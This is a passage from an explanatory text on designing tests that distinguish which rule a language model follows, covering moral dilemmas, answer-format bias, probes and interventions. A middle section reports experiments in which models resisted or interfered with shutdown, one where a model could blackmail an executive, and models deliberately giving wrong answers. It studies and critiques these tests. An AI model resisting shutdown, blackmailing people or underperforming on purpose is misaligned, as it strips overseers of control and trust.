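A coin toss now scores 0 on C and N and 0.5 on I, and a program that never acts scores 1 on I. Neither is scored as following moral principles. The table also provides a partial check on the model, because subtracting the left column from the right should give the same C in both rows. If the two values clearly differ, the model doesn't fit the answers.

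The extra measure can reverse an interpretation. Psychopaths accept more harm in traditional dilemmas, which made them look utilitarian. In a discussion hosted by Minds Online, Gawronski called that description misleading because, in the CNI analyses, they were less sensitive to both consequences and norms, and more willing to act regardless of either.

However, the label "inaction" is an interpretation. If the question is whether an action would be acceptable, a bias against saying yes produces the same answers as a bias towards doing nothing, and I includes both.

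In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin object more broadly that the model depends on "perverse" answers, which go against both consequences and norms. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in process dissociation. Ann accepted the harm in 20% of the dilemmas where both principles opposed it. If she had never done so, U + (1 − U)·D would equal 1, and D would have to be 1 whenever U was below 1. U and D could no longer vary separately, and the score would again depend only on the dilemmas where the principles conflict. Baron and Goodwin suspect that many perverse answers come from ambiguous dilemmas, for instance when a reader disagrees with the researchers about which outcome is better.

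The model's developers replied that the critics had misunderstood the model and confused patterns in people's answers with the mental processes behind them. A tester who only wants to know whether a language model's answers change with consequences can accept that reply and claim nothing about processes. But ambiguous dilemmas would still distort the result, because the tester would have put some of them in the wrong cell of the table.

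In the same discussion, Gawronski also acknowledged that the set of dilemmas is too small to fit the model to one person. A tester can ask a language model the same dilemma a hundred times, but repetition does not average out the peculiarities of a few stories.

### Moral dilemmas for language models

Some research that combines these methods with language models still measures people. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), for example, used ten dilemmas of each kind to estimate human participants' inclinations.

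In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six language models dilemmas designed for the CNI model. Each language model rated how acceptable an action was, first alone and then in discussion with one or two copies of itself. The main analysis compares ratings across the four types of dilemma and does not estimate the C, N and I parameters. With all language models pooled, discussion significantly raised the ratings in only one type, where acting was better for overall welfare and respected the norm. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that discussion made the language models more sensitive to consequences without changing their respect for norms or their preference for inaction.

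That type of dilemma can't support the conclusion by itself. A stronger response to consequences, a stronger response to norms and a weaker preference for inaction would each raise its ratings, so higher ratings can't distinguish between the three explanations. The evidence that the ratings rose is also weak (p = 0.045). In addition, the paper's discussion of one model, Llama 3.3, describes the same type as having the worst outcomes. If that were right, higher ratings would suggest less sensitivity to consequences.

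*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) makes models choose in trolley dilemmas, where someone must decide which of two groups a runaway vehicle will kill, and classifies the reasoning they write down. More capable models gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size, and more consequentialist reasons when the sizes differed. Counting lives can't decide between equal groups, so a model's overall balance of reasons will depend on how many of the test's dilemmas have equal groups.

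### Crossing a rule's text with its purpose

Legal rules provide another pair of readings. A restaurant has a sign that says "No Dogs Permitted", and its purpose is to stop pets from disturbing customers. A model may judge violations by the text, by the purpose or by both. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used stories for every combination:

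| | Purpose violated | Purpose respected |
|---|---|---|
| Text violated | An unruly pet dog | A blind man's guide dog |
| Text respected | A naughty pet monkey | Colleagues dining without animals |

People and models rated on a seven-point scale whether each character broke the rule. The average ratings for the four cells give two effects:

text effect = ½·[(both violated + text only) − (purpose only + neither)]

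purpose effect = ½·[(both violated + purpose only) − (text only + neither)]

The difference between the text and purpose effects is the text-only rating minus the purpose-only rating, so it can be calculated from the conflicts alone. Calculating their sum requires the shared items, because it equals the rating for "both violated" minus the rating for "neither". Suppose two models each give 5 to the guide dog, which violates only the text, and 3 to the monkey, which violates only the purpose. The first model gives 6 when both are violated and 2 when neither is, so its text effect is 3 and its purpose effect is 1. The second gives 5 and 3, so its text effect is 2 and its purpose effect is 0. A test with only the guide dog and the monkey would not show that purpose has no effect on the second model's ratings.

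A general tendency to agree raises all four ratings, so it cancels out of both effects unless it pushes some ratings to the top of the scale.

In the first experiment, 115 people and four language models judged stories about four rules. Some stories came from an earlier study, and the researchers wrote the others after the models' training data ended. The rules' text and purpose affected the ratings of people and of every model, for both old and new stories. The models therefore can't have been relying only on memorised answers to the published stories.

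The new stories also changed the balance between the cues, although Nunes and colleagues had tried to match them to the old ones. Violating the text raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points in the old stories and 2.8 in the new. The models shifted in the same direction, with purpose influencing them more in the new stories. Nunes and colleagues take this as a sign that the models respond to subtle differences that people also notice. The shift also shows that crossing the cues doesn't make them equally strong, so a claim that a model is influenced more by text than by purpose would depend partly on who wrote the stories.

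Another experiment used a control that should affect people but not models. People who have to wait 15 seconds before answering give more weight to the text than people who have to answer within four seconds. Telling a model about a time limit doesn't change how much computation it does when it answers with a single number. The instruction didn't affect the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, and Nunes and colleagues think it shouldn't affect a competent model. In a later group of models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, which the researchers see as a possible sign of memorisation. But some of the prompts told these models that they were participants in a study, so they may have been imitating someone under time pressure.

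The design also does not exclude an unlisted rule. The unruly dog and the naughty monkey both disturb other diners, while the guide dog does not. A model that judged whether someone behaved badly would show a purpose effect without considering why the restaurant made its rule.

### Rules crossed with facts

Crossing can also show whether a model uses everything in the question. *Which Differences Matter?* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) combines two arithmetic rules with two sets of records to make groups of four questions. Within a group, changing only the rule or only the records flips the correct answer. A model that ignores either one, and always gives the same answer to the same question, can get at most two of the four right.

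In one group, a small language model picked record 1 all four times. After further training, it changed its answer when the records changed, but gave the same pair of answers under both rules. It scored 50% both before and after the training, although it ignored the whole question at first and only the rule later.

Lai and colleagues also counted how often a model got all four questions in a group right. The further training raised this joint score from 0.5% to 13%, and accuracy on the individual questions from 34% to 53%. Ordinary errors also lower the joint score, so a score of 13% doesn't prove that the model usually ignores part of the question. If the model got each question right 53% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all four right only about 8% of the time. Lai and colleagues therefore recombined the model's answers across groups, and found that the overall joint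 scores were within the range this produced. The pattern of answers within a group is more informative, because a model that repeatedly gives the same pair of answers under both rules is probably not using the rules.

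## Changing the prompt and the form of the answer

Lai and colleagues changed the rule or the records in a question and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. A tester can also keep the problem the same and change only the prompt's wording or the required form of the answer.

Changing the prompt or the form of the answer separates two interpretations only if they predict different effects. Suppose a learner calls a green circle "dax", either because it goes by colour or because it always picks the first name offered. If the tester adds the instruction "go by shape", an obedient learner of either kind will switch to "fep", the name that matches the shape. The switch shows that the learner can use shape when told to, but not which rule it used before. Reversing the order of the names is more useful, because a learner that goes by colour should still say "dax", while one that picks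 the first name should now say "fep".

Bayes' rule puts a number on the difference:

odds on colour after the result = odds before × P(result | colour) / P(result | first name)

If 95% of both kinds of learner obey the instruction, the fraction is 0.95/0.95 = 1 and the odds don't change. If a colour learner says "dax" after the swap 95% of the time and a first-name learner says it 5% of the time, a single "dax" multiplies the odds that the model learned colour by 0.95/0.05 = 19.

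### Letters, order and free answers

Multiple-choice tests often score a language model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) measured how uneven these probabilities are when there is no question to answer. They gave five models a prompt in which all four options read "choice", and tried the letters in all 24 orders. Every model gave A the highest probability, wherever it appeared in the list.

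They then sorted MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 exam-style questions, by the letter of the correct answer. GPT-2 got almost everything right when the answer was A and almost everything wrong otherwise. Its overall accuracy of 23% looks like the result of random guessing, but it came from choosing A almost every time. Two Llama models also favoured A on the empty prompt, but their accuracy hardly depended on the letter of the correct answer. An empty prompt can therefore reveal a bias that has little effect when the model answers real questions.

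Moore and colleagues made four versions of the test to stop the habit from earning points. The correct answer is never A in the first, never B in the second, and so on, and a model's score is its lowest accuracy on the four. Mistral dropped from 39% on the ordinary test to 27%, and Llama 3 only from 57% to 56%.

This scoring has a bias of its own. Suppose two models can each answer 40% of the questions without guessing. On the rest, one always picks A and the other picks a letter at random. Both get about 55% on the ordinary test. On the new test, the first model scores 40% and the second still scores 55%, although both can answer the same share of questions without guessing.

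A second remedy made the task harder. Moore and colleagues gave each model the phrases "answer A is the", "answer B is the" and so on, and compared the probabilities of "best" as the next word. Because the same word is scored each time, differences in the letters' starting probabilities should no longer matter. In Mistral, a letter's starting probability was no longer linked to accuracy on questions with that answer. But Llama 3's accuracy on ordinary MMLU fell from 57% to 34%, so a tester who used only this format would have concluded that it knew far less.

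Letting the model write its own answer avoids the letters but adds other difficulties. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) compares formats on 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In one comparison, the models either chose among fixed answers or wrote their own. In the other, the researchers either measured the probability the model gave to a word or sentence, or asked the model a question such as "Which of the following two sentences is more grammatically correct?"

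Hu and Frank expected the more demanding format to hurt small models most. They found this in three of four tasks: completing number patterns, predicting the last word of a passage and judging grammar. For tasks scored right or wrong, they measured the gap between formats in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is accuracy.

Guessing can produce the same pattern when one format offers fixed answers and the other doesn't. If a small model knows nothing about a set of two-option questions, it gets 50% by guessing but perhaps 1% when it has to write the answer, a gap of 4.6 in log odds. A large model that knows 80% of the answers gets 90% with two options and 80% without them, a gap of 0.8. The gap shrinks as models improve, even though the small model had no hidden ability. The comparison between probabilities and stated judgements is safer, because guessing gives 50% on the grammar task in both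 formats and the word-prediction task uses probabilities throughout. The evidence is strong for word prediction (p = 0.005) and weaker for grammar (p = 0.046).

Hu and Frank's fourth task, a set of trick questions, shows how a forced choice can credit a model with too much. For example, if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first. On questions like this, the small models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, so the forced choice scored them as reasoning correctly, even though they gave other, stranger answers a higher probability than either. The large models gave the tempting answer a much higher probability than the correct one, and so scored worse.

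A test's format can also hide a model's ability. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use the term "auxiliary oversight" for a tester's failure to notice that something other than a lack of competence caused a model's errors. Some of the models Hu and Frank tested did no better than chance when asked which sentence was more grammatical, but gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability well over half the time. The question evidently kept these models from showing that they could tell the sentences apart. Probabilities aren't always the correct measure, though, since a 5-gram model can also give many grammatical sentences the higher probability.

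The models in both 2024 papers were small or had no training as assistants, so newer assistants might be expected to cope better with a change of format. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and still found large differences. Each model first produced something that fitted a description and then judged, in a separate prompt, whether it did. Because the tests had different chances of accidental agreement, the researchers rescaled the agreement rate C using the chance rate c:

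adjusted agreement = (C − c) / (1 − c)

A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.89 when they gave an example of a concept and then judged that example, and 0.60 when they listed several examples. In another test, they rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered it. They averaged 0.40 on that test, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 0.71 and GPT-5.2 scoring 0.13.

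Low agreement on that last test may mean that the model avoids "none of the above", or that it rewrote the question badly and then correctly picked an option that was still right. If avoidance is common, adding "neither" to a forced choice will catch fewer unlisted rules than the tester hopes. High agreement doesn't prove understanding. In a set of medical cases, the models with higher self-agreement also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified.

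### Examples that fit two rules

Language models can pick up a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, and those examples can be as ambiguous as the green diamonds and purple circles. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) built such prompts in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Two features of a text, such as its sentiment and its punctuation, predicted the label equally well in every example. They then tested GPT-3 models on new texts in which the two features predicted different labels. The models had clear preferences, and strongly favoured sentiment over punctuation.

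Si and colleagues then tried to shift these preferences with an instruction that described the intended feature or with label words that hinted at it. Many of these changes had some effect, but strong preferences were hard to overcome.

Neutral labels test which cue the model prefers, and adding an instruction tests how far a prompt can override that preference. A model that still follows sentiment when told to use punctuation may strongly prefer sentiment or have low sensitivity to punctuation. Testing it on punctuation alone would help to tell which.

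The label words matter for ordinary tests too. A tester who labels the examples "good" and "bad" hints that sentiment is the rule. If the model then classifies by sentiment, the tester can't tell whether it would have done so with the labels "0" and "1".

Prompts can also change the score in a cue-conflict test. In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer questions about pictures. By changing only the prompt, they moved the share of shape answers from as low as 49% to as high as 72%. The pictures stayed the same, so unequal cues can't explain this change, though unequal cues may have raised or lowered the whole range. A shape score for such a model therefore describes the model and its prompt together, and a tester who uses only one prompt reports only one point in the range.

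### The shutdown tests

A dispute about whether some language models resist being shut down centres on the effect of wording. In the test that started it, a model works through a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it is told that its next request for a problem will trigger a shutdown. It can make the request and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

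Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, first reported in 2025 that some models interfered. Its researchers later expanded the experiment to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. In that work, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found that the rate depended heavily on the model and on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow the shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a philosophical critique of arguments about AI risk, gives these rates from the experiment:

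| What the prompt said about shutdown | Share of runs with resistance |
|---|---|
| No instruction to allow it | 88% to 95% for GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 |
| Allow it | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% |
| Allow it even if it interferes with the task | Grok 4 67% |
| Allowing it takes priority over any other instruction | Grok 4 2% |

The instructions in the table came in the user's message. Models obeyed the same kind of instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. This difference surprised Schlatter and colleagues, and may help explain why the highest rate they report despite an explicit instruction is 97%, well above the 72% in the table.

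Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test in 2025, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 7% of runs with no instruction about shutdown, the model immediately made the request that would trigger it. An instruction to allow shutdown raised this to 84%, and a clearer one that gave shutdown priority over everything else raised it to 100% of 1,000 runs. The team concluded that the earlier behaviour came from unclear instructions about what to do when the task and shutdown conflicted.

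The DeepMind team counted anything except an immediate request as a failure to comply, including an attempt to hand in the answers early, so the 7% doesn't mean that the model resisted in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted a failure only when the model got around the shutdown. A model that tries to save its work and then lets the machine stop would fail DeepMind's test and pass Palisade's, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable.

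The clearest prompt both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep requesting problems, the action that would trigger the shutdown. In some earlier failures, the model had stopped acting altogether, apparently as a way of complying. The added instruction may therefore explain part of the final rise from 84% to 100%.

A small replication published by BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, has the same limitation. With Palisade's wording in the system prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with the 23% Palisade had found. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, it resisted in none of 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The replication used Palisade's measure, so DeepMind's stricter scoring can't explain the drop. But it changed the system prompt, the user's message and the wording of the questions together, so its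 results don't show which change mattered.

### What a clearer order can reveal

Critics of DeepMind's conclusion objected that a model that obeys a clear order may still have had some other reason for resisting when the order was weaker. Similarly, an employee who goes home when her manager tells her to might have stayed late to finish a report, because she thought the manager wanted her to, or because she likes the office. Her obedience fits all three explanations.

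The table shows what four interpretations of the resistance predict for three changes to the test. The last column assumes that the instruction is weak enough to leave some resistance.

| Reading | Shutdown clearly has priority | Shutdown comes after the task | Prompt warns of permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions were unclear | Resistance stops | Stops | Little change |
| Finishing the task outweighed a weak instruction | Stops | Stops | Little change |
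| Self-preservation outweighed a weak instruction | Stops | May continue | Rises |
| Self-preservation outweighs any instruction | Continues | Continues | Stays high |

The first change rules out only the last reading. This is still useful, because a model that no instruction could restrain would be the most alarming case. But it cannot show that the instructions had been unclear.

The second change is more informative. The DeepMind team asked for the shutdown only after the model had finished the maths problems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. This result favours the first two readings. The models could still have had a weak tendency towards self-preservation that did not show because the request was plain and there was no competing task.

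The evidence on deletion is mixed. When the DeepMind team told models that a newer model would replace them, compliance stayed at 100%. But the prompt already gave shutdown clear priority, and all but the last reading predict compliance in that case. In Palisade's 2025 trials, which used a weaker instruction, a warning that the model would never run again increased resistance in all the models tested with it. Self-preservation would explain this increase, but so would the models treating the warning as a cue to act out a familiar kind of story. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the situation as fictional.

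A lack of clarity doesn't explain everything either. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs after an instruction to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task. That instruction addresses the conflict that the DeepMind team blamed for the confusion. For this model, the second reading, in which finishing the task outweighed an instruction, seems more likely than the first. Thorstad regards the problem as largely confined to Grok 4. That fits the rates for instructions in the user's message, but it fits the system prompt results less well, because o4-mini resisted there too.

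Both sides can accept much of this. Schlatter and colleagues mention incomplete tasks in their paper's title, and their abstract describes models that subvert a shutdown to finish one. The two sides now disagree mainly about what follows. One side finds task completion worrying enough, because nearly any task is harder to finish after a shutdown, so a model could resist in many situations without any lasting goal of its own. The other replies that a goal supplied in the prompt is easier to limit with another line in the prompt than a goal that a model carries from one task to the next. The trials support this reply for this one test and these models, all from 2025. They don't establish that prompts will always include a suitable line when one is needed.

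### The same conflict with a harmless story

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, criticise shutdown tests as part of a wider complaint about research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but seldom estimated how often such combinations would occur by chance. One of them later reviewed recordings of every session and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

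Summerfield and colleagues argue that the story in a shutdown test can make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose a prompt tells a model to recommend one dessert, but also tells it that another is better. If the model sometimes recommends one and sometimes the other, nobody will conclude that it is dangerous. They consider this case formally equivalent to many results in the scheming literature, where a model receives two conflicting goals and doesn't always follow the one the researchers prefer.

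The comparison suggests a control in which a tester could keep the maths problems and the wording of the instruction, but replace the shutdown with a harmless interruption, such as a switch to a different set of problems. If a model got around both equally often, its behaviour would have little to do with shutdown. If it got around the shutdown much more often, unclear instructions alone couldn't explain the difference. Palisade's 2025 trials made a smaller change of this kind by asking models to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself". Resistance fell in o3 but not in the other models.

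Other tests for scheming are also missing controls. In one experiment, models gave wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects more often when researchers told them to than when they were given ordinary instructions. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities from evaluators. Summerfield and colleagues point out that it could also be explained by models following instructions, which is much less worrying. In a chess study, the definition of cheating was broad enough to include unexpected moves, which might simply have been bad ones.

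Summerfield and colleagues also object to describing the results in terms of what models know, want or pretend. One paper reported that models "often know when they are being evaluated" because the models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a network that can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes but doesn't thereby know whether its own computer is indoors. Success at sorting transcripts fits two readings, that a model recognises tests in general or that it is aware of its own situation, and the paper's title states the second.

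A researcher who worked on several of the criticised experiments published a reply that accepted much of this, including that any claim about how often models misbehave needs controls. He made an exception for experiments that look for failures in a system that is supposed to have none. If a developer claims that a model never blackmails anyone, one clear case refutes the claim, whatever the model would have done under another prompt. This defence is sound, provided that nobody treats the case as an estimate of the model's usual behaviour.

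He rejected the complaint about language. Summerfield and colleagues had compared models to actors, whose roles reveal little about the actors. He replied that beliefs and goals can then belong to the role, and that most users meet the model in the role of a helpful assistant. The choice of words matters less if the tester states what each description predicts. "The assistant tries to preserve itself" predicts resistance after the maths problems are finished, and a tester can check that without settling whether a model has desires.

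In a later review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the wider evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. They based it on two studies, neither of which was Palisade's. One tested 16 models in fictional crises, including one in which a model could blackmail the executive who planned to shut it down. Uuk and colleagues note that the scenario made a harmful act the only way for the model to keep its goal, so the result may reflect problem-solving rather than self-preservation. They also consider role-play and instruction-following possible explanations.

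A crossed version of that scenario would also let the model achieve its goal while allowing the shutdown, for example by handing the work to a colleague, or prevent the shutdown while abandoning its goal. A model that only pursues its goal should take the first option whenever it is available, and one that tries to preserve itself should sometimes take the second.

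## Reading the rule from the model's internals

The dispute over the shutdown tests is hard to settle partly because different tendencies can produce the same answers. Researchers can also look for evidence in a model's internals. They can record the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, or change those numbers and run the model again. They hope to identify the model's rule this way even when its answers fit several rules.

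### What a probe finds

The numbers a model computes from a particular input are its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one piece of information from them. With the learner that calls a green circle "dax", a researcher might proceed like this:

1. Show the learner 1,000 objects and save one layer's activations for each.
2. Label each set of activations "green" or "purple", according to the object that produced it.
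3. Train the probe on 800 of these sets, without changing the learner.
4. Test the probe on the other 200.

If the probe gets 98% right, the layer contains information about colour, but the learner may not use it. A second probe might identify the shapes just as well, and both probes could succeed whether the learner goes by colour or by shape. Even a probe on the raw pixels could tell green from purple, before the learner had computed anything.

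A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A powerful probe might simply identify the word and memorise its usual label. To measure this, they made a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They then calculated

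selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the activations, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Accuracy and selectivity also favoured different layers of ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

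*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes, but these tasks have their own faults. A real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes pure memorisation the best strategy for the control task, which is not true of real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a control task made one kind of probe look the least selective of those compared, although another check had suggested the opposite.

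The control also has to match the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls, so they had detected more than position.

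A selective probe still shows only that the model's internals contain the information, but decoded information can help to interpret behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to show this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid, one step at a time, with the whole grid in its prompt. A wrong step has at least two possible explanations: the model may be pursuing something else, or it may be heading for the goal with a mistaken picture of the grid.

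The behavioural tests gave some support to each reading. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no significant difference to the model's performance, as we would expect if it was following the goal rather than a directional habit. But when a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

The researchers then used probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations. A linear probe got about 39% of the squares right and a small neural network about 70%. The neural network probe usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but seldom found the walls. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the decoded one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a poor map rather than a different goal.

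However, the 58% should be compared with chance. On a map without walls, two of the four moves bring the agent closer to any goal in a different row and column, so random moves would look right about half the time. On small and medium-sized grids with few walls, the share reached 88%, which is harder to explain by chance. An error in the decoded map may also come from the probe. Researchers can check this by training two probes on separate halves of the data. If both put the goal in the same wrong square, the error is more likely to be in the model's activations.

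The timing of the recording also matters. The decoded map was 75% accurate before the model reasoned about its move and 60% accurate afterwards, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 40% to 54%. A researcher who recorded only the later activations would have underestimated how much the model had encoded about the grid.

### Changing the activations

A causal intervention changes a model's activations or components to test whether its answers change as an interpretation predicts. Like swapping the order of the names, it can show whether a learner calls the green circle "dax" because of its colour or because "dax" comes first. The researcher runs the learner on a purple circle, saves the activations that seem to represent colour, and inserts them into a new run on the green circle. A learner that uses colour should now say "fep", while one that picks the first name should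 still say "dax".

Either result can mislead. The answer may stay the same because the learner has a second copy of the colour elsewhere, or change because the inserted activations don't fit with the others and disrupt the computation. To check for disruption, the researcher can insert activations from a different green object, which should not change the answer.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of control on an agent that Di Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71% of the time.

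The preference behind this percentage varies with the layout of the maze. A simple statistical model predicted the agent's choice in 82% of mazes from three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the fork in the route to the cheese. Being close to the cheese made the agent more likely to go for it, so a tester who placed the cheese nearer the fork would probably record a stronger preference.

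The researchers examined 128 channels in one layer of the network, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, the high values moved with the cheese. The researchers then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with the same channels' activations from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The location of the cheese therefore explains most of the effect, but the channels probably carry some other information too, or the swap itself caused some disruption.

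Editing just one of 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent to the matching part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

These experiments show convincingly that the cheese's location affects the agent's moves through the 11 channels, but they show much less about its tendency to go to the corner. The researchers found the channels by looking for activations that moved with the cheese. The corner is fixed, so no activations could move with it in the same way. Finding 11 channels for the cheese and none for the corner therefore doesn't show that the cheese matters more to the agent. The search was better suited to detecting the cheese goal, just as images with clear colours and faint outlines are better suited to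 detecting a rule based on colour.

### Predicting a rule and explaining it

Activations can also reveal a rule without helping to carry it out. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training strings. "Equal count" accepts a string with as many opening as closing brackets. "Nested" also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket.

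| String | Equal count | Nested | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()(())` | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `(()))` | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `))((()` | Accept | Reject | Diagnostic test |

The models got at least 99% of ordinary strings right. On 1,000 diagnostic strings, most models fell into two groups, each matching one of the two listed rules. A third group, all with a single layer, accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. About 55% of the diagnostic strings begin with a closing bracket, so these models scored about 55% for "nested", which could be mistaken for a mixture of the two listed rules. Li and colleagues identified the unlisted rule because the models in this group gave almost identical answers. These models didn't use that rule on ordinary strings, where it would have accepted half of the unacceptable ones.

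The researchers looked at a model's attention heads, which set how much each earlier symbol contributes to the current computation, to predict which rule the model would follow. They defined the depth at each symbol as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In `))((()`, the depths are −1, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 0. A string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets is properly nested only if the depth never falls below zero.

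Some models had a head whose attention to symbols at negative depth differed clearly from its attention to other symbols. Li and colleagues identified these heads using only ordinary strings. Models with such a head usually followed the nested rule on the diagnostic strings, both among two-layer models and among three-layer models. No single-layer model had such a head, and none learned the nested rule.

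Li and colleagues tested whether the heads detect negative depths and the model then rejects the string. They made every head spread its attention evenly, which removes any special treatment of negative depths. Models whose heads always favoured negative depths then followed the nested rule less, as expected. But models with a different and much more common kind of head, which favours negative depths only when the string ends at a negative depth, followed the rule more. These heads had been interfering with the nested rule, even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it.

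The intervention changed all the heads at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The nested rule rejects every diagnostic string, so the improvement may also come from a bias towards rejecting strings. Accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.5% on average, so the models weren't generally damaged, but the intervention may still have changed how they handle unfamiliar strings.

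A tester can use the attention patterns to predict whether a model will accept `))((()`, even if they play no part in the decision, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. A developer who wants to change the rule needs to know what causes the decision. Li and colleagues argue that prediction is a worthwhile aim in itself, and their results support this view for models of this kind.

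The prediction still depends on a behavioural test, because Li and colleagues learned what the heads indicate by comparing them with many models' answers to the diagnostic strings. Any response bias in those answers would carry over into the prediction.

### When a model contains more than one rule

Researchers sometimes find signs of two rules in the same network. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained transformers on the question-formation task, where the model can move either the main auxiliary (the hierarchical rule) or the first one (the linear rule). They took a model partway through training and looked for smaller networks inside it by switching off some of its 48 attention heads. An automatic search decided which heads to remove, without changing any of the model's other parameters. The results depended on what the search was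 trying to achieve:

| Aim of the search | Hierarchical answers to diagnostic questions |
|---|---|
| No heads removed | 30% |
| Fit the training examples | 23% |
| Give hierarchical answers to 100 diagnostic questions | 100% |
| Fit the training examples but avoid those hierarchical answers | 0% |

The last network still got every ordinary question right, so its answers matched the linear rule exactly. In similar searches at other points in training, the linear network first appeared after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000. At that point, the full model gave hierarchical answers only 5% of the time. Both networks could still be found for most of the rest of training.

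The search might have created these networks, because choosing among 48 heads leaves a great deal of freedom. Ahuja and colleagues therefore ran the same searches on networks with random parameters, and all of them failed. That control is useful but rather easy to pass, because a random network has no working parts to select from. In a stricter control, they added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. The search then found no linear network, even with 128 combinations of search settings. When the extra examples fit only the linear rule, it found no hierarchical network. This is good evidence that the ambiguous training data produced both kinds of network.

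It is less clear which of them is the learned rule. If the term means the regularity that governs the model's answers, neither network qualifies when the full model gives 30% hierarchical answers, because the whole model is then following some combination of the two. If the term includes rules the model could follow after losing a few heads, it has learned both. The second sense matters to anyone who plans to compress the model, since removing heads could change its answers to unfamiliar questions without lowering its score on ordinary ones.

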